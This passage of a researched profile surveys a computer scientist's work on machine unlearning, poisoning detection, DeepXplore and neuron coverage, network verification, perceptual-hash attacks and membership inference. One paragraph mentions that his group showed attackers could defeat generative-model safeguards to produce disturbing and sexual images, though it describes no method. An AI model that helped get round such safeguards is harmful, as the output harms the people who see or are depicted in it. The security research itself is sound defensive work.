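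It also flagged a median of 9.2% of good emails, which undermines one of the paper's main claims. Cao and colleagues say that when 1% of the data is polluted, the administrator has to inspect only 3% of the training set, made up of 2% in checked reports and 1% in polluted emails. That figure leaves out the false alarms, which at the median rate would bring the total to about 12%. This would still be a big saving over checking everything, but smaller than the thirtyfold saving in the paper.

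KARMA was also slow, taking a median of 6.2 times as long as training the filter, and it needs enough reports of misclassified emails. When given a tenth of those emails, it found only 83.2% of the pollution in one attack, although repeating the process three times with new reports raised this to 98.2%.

The grant was also meant to produce statistical tests of whether unlearning had worked. Researchers are still working on this problem. The homepage of Cheng-Long Wang, who did a remote internship with Cao, lists a 2025 USENIX Security paper on measuring how completely a model has forgotten a single sample.

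### Why deep networks are harder

Neither the 2015 paper nor the 2018 one tested a deep neural network, the kind of model behind today's chatbots and image generators. Training such a network means adjusting millions or billions of parameters in small steps, each based on a random batch of data. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a post on the machine learning security blog cleverhans, explains that this randomness and the order of the data make it hard to work out what one sample contributed. Each step depends on the parameters left by all the steps before it, so there is no short list of totals from which to subtract the sample.

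In principle, Cao and Yang's approach for algorithms that learn in rounds also covers gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. But a network has a vast number of possible solutions, and training normally starts from random parameters. If training instead continues from the finished network after a sample is deleted, the network may barely change, because it already fits the remaining data well. It can then keep traces of the deleted sample, and there is no reason to expect that retraining from scratch would have produced the same network.

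The cleverhans researchers got around this by dividing the training data among several networks, so that forgetting a sample means retraining only part of the system. In *TWC*, a 2022 summary of the grant, Cao counts a 2021 paper on "deep" unlearning among the project's follow-ups.

Cao's 2025 CV lists no unlearning papers after KARMA, but he returned to the subject in January 2026. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, describe retraining as infeasible in practice when deletion requests are frequent and large. They work on certified unlearning, which accepts a small, measurable difference from retraining. For every set T of possible models, it requires

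Pr[unlearned model in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in T] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are small, someone who sees the model can hardly tell whether it was unlearned or retrained. This is stricter in one way than the 2015 standard for k-means, since it asks how likely a result is and not merely whether it could occur.

The usual method estimates the retrained model in one step, then adds random noise to hide the remaining error. The noise must be proportional to Δ, the largest possible distance between the estimate and the retrained model. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard deviation of the noise must be at least 4.8 times Δ, so a poor estimate can require enough noise to ruin the model.

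Guo and Cao argue that existing methods produce poor estimates because they assume deletions are random. Real requests may come mostly from one country or concern one sensitive topic, and removing that data changes the overall mix. In a test on small images, the existing method lost more accuracy as this change grew. Their alternative takes several shorter steps and checks after each one whether the model's error fell about as much as predicted. If it did not, the method tries a shorter step instead. The guarantee depends on how sharply the model's error can change within each step, which they suggest estimating in practice. This makes it weaker than the exact equality Cao and Yang proved for naive Bayes.

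No method can yet unlearn data from a large model efficiently and also prove that the data's influence is gone. Hsu (2025), in *The Unseen Threat*, found that across existing unlearning methods, image models could often still recognise slightly altered versions of the pictures they had supposedly forgotten. With language models, the unlearning itself can expose the deleted text to an attacker. University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory* describes a 2026 method that starts from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the unwanted data. The researchers briefly train this copy on the data, measure how its parameters change and subtract the change from the final model. The method did well on standard unlearning tests, but the subtraction only estimates the data's effect during the original training.

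### What Cao said in 2016, and the 2025 awards

In 2016 Cao told Lehigh University that forgetting systems should let users choose exactly what to remove, after which "all future operations run as if the data never existed". The university's article also repeats his and Yang's prediction that such systems would catch on easily, because people would share more data if they could take it back.

In March 2016, The Atlantic's Adrienne LaFrance asked Cao whether someone could misuse unlearning to tamper with a model. Cao answered that systems could check who was making the request (article reposted in Low, *Machine Unlearning*, 2016). For example, he said, when Europeans ask Google to remove search results about them, "Google needs a scan of the requester's photo ID". He also mentioned passwords and fingerprints as options. Such checks would stop strangers from deleting someone else's data, but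 would not stop a malicious user from withdrawing their own data to weaken a model.

The 2015 paper won a Test of Time Award for introducing the concept of machine unlearning, according to Columbia University's *Four Professors Recognized with Test of Time Awards*. The International Congress of Basic Science also gave the paper a Frontiers of Science Award in 2025.

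## What has he done in machine learning security since, and what has he said about AI?

Unlearning repairs a model after someone has found the data that spoiled it. In 2017 Cao and Junfeng Yang, with Kexin Pei and Suman Jana of Columbia, turned to finding a model's mistakes. Developers usually tested a neural network on labelled examples held back from training. These test sets seldom contain rare conditions, such as a white lorry against a bright sky, and adding them takes a lot of manual labelling.

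### Making networks disagree

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) avoided labelling test inputs by running several networks with the same task on the same input. If one self-driving network turns left and the others turn right, one is probably wrong, and nobody has to supply the right answer. Programmers had long tested ordinary software this way.

DeepXplore creates the disagreements itself. It starts from an input on which all the networks agree, say a picture of a car, and changes the picture so that one network becomes less confident that it shows a car while the others stay confident. It also tries to activate a neuron, one of the network's small computing units, that no earlier test input has activated. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a chosen threshold. The two aims together give a quantity to maximise:

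Σ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ fₙ(x)

Here Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that network k assigns to the original answer c. The sum covers every network except j, the one DeepXplore is designed to mislead, and fₙ(x) is the output of the unused neuron. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the terms. DeepXplore keeps the networks' parameters fixed and changes the input in small steps in the direction that increases the total fastest.

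The team allowed only realistic changes, because unrestricted ones would soon produce nonsense. DeepXplore could brighten or darken a whole picture, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches like dirt on a lens. With Android malware, it could add entries to the file that declares an app's permissions and components but not remove any, so the app would still work. In one case, a driving network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker.

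The team tested three networks on each of five datasets, with 2,000 starting inputs per network.

| Data | Disagreements found, per network | Neurons activated by ten ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 827 to 1,968 | 26–33% |
| General photographs | 1,969 to 1,996 | 0.3–1.5% |
| Driving footage | 1,720 to 1,930 | 2.5–3.9% |
| PDF files, harmless and malicious | 789 to 1,253 | 17–20% |
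| Android apps, harmless and malicious | 2,000 | 10–29% |

All three digit networks had scored above 98% on the standard test. A laptop needed about a second, on average, to find each error.

The right-hand column is the team's argument for a new measure of how thorough a test is. Programmers often measure the share of a program's lines that their tests run, but ten random inputs ran every line of code behind all 15 networks. Pei and colleagues proposed "neuron coverage", the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. (Their formula mistakenly requires every input to activate the neuron, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.)

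Training on DeepXplore's inputs could also improve a network. The team labelled 100 of them by majority vote among the networks and added them to the digits training set. This raised accuracy by 1–3% more than adding the same number of random examples or adversarial ones (inputs with tiny changes designed to fool a network).

In another experiment, the team polluted training data by relabelling 30% of the nines as ones, then trained a network on it. DeepXplore generated images that a clean network classified as nines and the polluted one classified as ones. The team then identified 95.6% of the polluted samples by looking for the training images most similar to these. An operator who has been attacked would seldom have the clean network this method needed, but KARMA, a year later, worked without one.

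DeepXplore works only if the networks it compares differ enough to give different outputs for some inputs. When the team trained two networks on sets that differed by one image in 60,000, DeepXplore found no such input within 1,000 steps. It also cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

### Does neuron coverage find errors?

Pei and colleagues' evidence for neuron coverage was mixed. In three runs on handwritten digits, searching for unused neurons moved the generated images 7–30% further from the originals but reduced the number of disagreements by 10–14%. The team considered this worthwhile because many disagreements can have the same cause and the new images were more diverse. But it measured diversity as distance from the starting image, and two images can be far from the original and still resemble each other.

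Other researchers questioned the measure. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that earlier tools probably found errors because they searched for inputs that fool a network, not because their tests had high coverage.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a larger scale. They modified two standard algorithms for fooling networks to increase coverage as well, and generated more than 200,000 images for eight networks. Of 64 results, only two showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. This is good evidence against using coverage as a target, but weaker evidence against DeepXplore as a whole, because they made only small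 pixel changes and did not look for disagreements between networks. They do not call neuron coverage useless, and they point out that researchers have similar doubts about line coverage in ordinary software.

Yan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing methods. According to *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a replication of their work, they found that a coverage-driven method uncovered fewer defects than one that followed the network's gradients, and did less to make the network robust.

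Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, tried to improve the measure by replacing the on-or-off threshold with a score for how the neurons in each layer vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, showed that adding tests can lower this score. For example, if two inputs give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding inputs with the values +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the tests now cover more cases. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any input that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests, and it varied by up to 10.42% in Kim and colleagues' experiments. DeepXplore's threshold avoids this problem because a neuron counts as covered once any test has activated it.

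In October 2026, *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to language models, including BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMa, which are old or small by current standards. Coverage measures usually reflected how varied a set of tests was, in 26 of 33 set-ups by one standard and 30 by another. But they barely responded to errors, as inputs that made a model fail added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise. So the measure's reputation has fallen, although researchers still credit DeepXplore with starting the field.

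Pei, Wang, Cao and six colleagues restated the case for neuron coverage in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* around 2019, before most of this criticism. They described activated neurons as a good indicator of the logic that a test exercises, but said that how to define coverage for some common network components was still an open problem.

### From testing to proof

Even thorough testing can't prove that a network makes no errors, so Pei, Cao, Yang and Jana built VeriVis, which checks every possible version of a picture under a given change. For example, it can establish that a network gives the same answer for a photograph rotated by any angle within five degrees. There are infinitely many angles in that range, but pixels have whole-number positions and colours, so only a limited number of different pictures can result. For an image with n pixels, at most n³ angles cover every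 case, or about 480 million for a small 28-by-28 image.

ReluVal and Neurify, two later tools from the same circle of researchers, do not appear in Cao's list of papers. They calculate limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs at once. Simple methods give limits that are too loose. Suppose one neuron computes 2x, another computes −x, and the network adds them, with x between 0 and 1. The true sum is x, so it also lies between 0 and 1. Treating the neurons separately gives ranges of 0 to 2 and −1 to 0, and therefore −1 to 2 for the sum. ReluVal avoids this by keeping the formulas in terms of x for as long as it can. Like VeriVis, these tools prove something only about the particular inputs someone checks, and Pei, Wang and colleagues could only hope that the results would extend to others.

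In his recent work on image matching, Cao also aims to provide proofs. A perceptual hash is a short code that should stay nearly the same when a picture is resized or compressed. The hashes in his fingerprinting study, by contrast, changed if a single pixel did. Online services can use perceptual hashes to recognise copies of known illegal images without storing the images. An attacker may alter an illegal picture until its code no longer matches, or alter an innocent picture until its code matches that of a known illegal image.

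In 2023 Cao, the Johns Hopkins cryptographer Matthew Green and five others published *Squint Hard Enough*, a paper on attacking perceptual hashes with machine learning. Yuchen Yang, Qichang Liu, Christopher Brix, Huan Zhang and Cao published *CertPHash* at USENIX Security in 2025. It uses "robust training" to work towards certified hashes. A certificate proves that no change below a certain size can move a picture's hash by more than a stated amount. It covers even unknown attacks within that size, but does not cover larger changes such as heavy cropping.

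### Was this record in the training data?

At Johns Hopkins, Cao also studied what a trained model reveals about the people in its data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's scan was in the training set reveals their diagnosis. Guessing whether a record was in the training set is called membership inference, and it is possible because models often make more confident predictions on examples from their training data.

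Earlier attackers usually trained a "shadow model", an imitation of the target, to learn how the target's answers differ between records it was trained on and records it wasn't. This works poorly if the imitation is unlike the target. In *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons*, Hui, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied how much an attacker could learn without a shadow model. In their default setting, the attacker sees only the probability the target gives each possible answer, and doesn't know the target's design or the correct answers.

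Their method, BlindMI, relies on how easy it is to make records that were almost certainly not in the training set, for instance by turning a photograph into an outline drawing. It puts 20 of these in a reference group and the records it is testing in another. It then moves one tested record at a time into the reference group and measures whether the model's average outputs for the two groups move apart or closer together.

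A simplified example uses only the model's highest probability for each record. Suppose the reference group has four records at 0.60, and the suspects are two members of the training set at 0.95 and two non-members at 0.60. The reference group averages 0.60 and the suspects average 0.775, a gap of 0.175. Moving a non-member into the reference group raises the suspects' average to 0.833 and leaves the reference average unchanged, so the gap grows to 0.233. Moving a member instead shrinks the gap to 0.047. BlindMI classifies a record as a non-member if moving it widens the gap, and repeats the process until nothing changes. The real version uses the three highest probabilities and a more flexible measure of distance.

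Hui and colleagues tested attacks on eight datasets, including retina scans, hospital stays, shopping histories and photographs of birds. They scored the attacks by F1, which combines the share of records flagged as members that are correct with the share of members found. BlindMI beat every earlier attack, by around 20 percentage points on some datasets.

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. In most of the tests, half the records were members, so an attacker who called every record a member would have scored 67%. The best earlier attack on the shopping data scored less than that, 59.6%, when the attacker didn't know the correct answers. A harder test, with 39 non-members for every member, is more convincing. Calling every record a member would score about 5% on it, while BlindMI scored over 50% and the best earlier attacks scored below 30%. In that test, however, the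 attacker also knew the correct answers.

The team tested BlindMI against four defences and reports that it could break them. One was differential privacy, the standard formal guarantee, which adds random noise during training. Training must be almost equally likely to produce a given model with or without any one record. Certified unlearning uses the same inequality for a different comparison. Adding more noise increases privacy but usually reduces accuracy.

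PrivateFL, from 2023, tries to reduce that loss of accuracy in federated learning, where many phones or hospitals train a shared model without sending their data to a central computer. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the parameters. Those changes can still reveal information about the records, so the participants add noise. To keep the shared model accurate, PrivateFL also transforms the data in a way tailored to each participant. Bo Hui, Yuchen Yang and Haolin Yuan, the first three names on BlindMI, also led this paper, again with Neil Gong of Duke University and Cao.

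Federated learning works less well when participants hold very different data, and the same group had proposed transformations to address this in 2022. Philippe Burlina of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, who co-wrote the 2022 paper and BlindMI, also worked with Cao on medical images. In 2023 they and others published EdgeMixup, a method for outlining the skin lesions of Lyme disease and diagnosing them more fairly. That year Cao also gave a talk at the University of Virginia on diagnosing skin disease with private federated learning.

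### Generative models and public statements

Cao's group showed in papers published in 2024, one of them already public in 2023, that attackers could defeat safeguards on generative AI models. *MIT Technology Review* and *IEEE Spectrum* covered the work on image generators in November 2023. Their headlines, as Cao lists them in his CV, focused on the disturbing and sexual pictures the systems could be made to produce.

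The press had been more optimistic about DeepXplore. In October 2017 The Next Web suggested that science "may have cured biased AI", and a Newsweek headline was about racist and sexist robots. The DeepXplore paper used digits, photographs, roads, PDFs and apps as its examples, and did not test for racism or sexism.

Cao said at the time that the team's ultimate goal was to test a system and be able to give its creators a firm answer, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Like Self-Driving Cars, Healthcare Must Solve Its Machine Learning Problem*. In the same article, Jana hoped to extend DeepXplore to chatbots and translation, and even to use it to find ethical violations.

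Cao's joint papers go further than his own recorded remarks. Pei, Wang and colleagues cite crashes involving Google and Tesla cars as reasons to check neural networks more thoroughly. They also argue that nobody can write a complete specification for a self-driving car, since it would amount to describing a human driver. They say developers should instead check limited properties, such as whether the car behaves the same after a slight change in lighting. However, Cao made this argument with eight co-authors, and it concerns the reliability of particular systems.

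His other public appearances have also been about specific problems. He spoke about fairness and privacy in medical AI at two universities in 2021 and chaired the programme committee of a workshop on deep learning security in 2024. Outside AI, he joined a 2016 panel on the dispute between Apple and the FBI.

None of the talks or press articles in Cao's CV has a title about AI alignment, AI regulation or catastrophic risk from AI, so the CV provides no basis for attributing a position on them to him. One talk title includes the word "existential", but it refers to prototype pollution as a possible threat to the World Wide Web.
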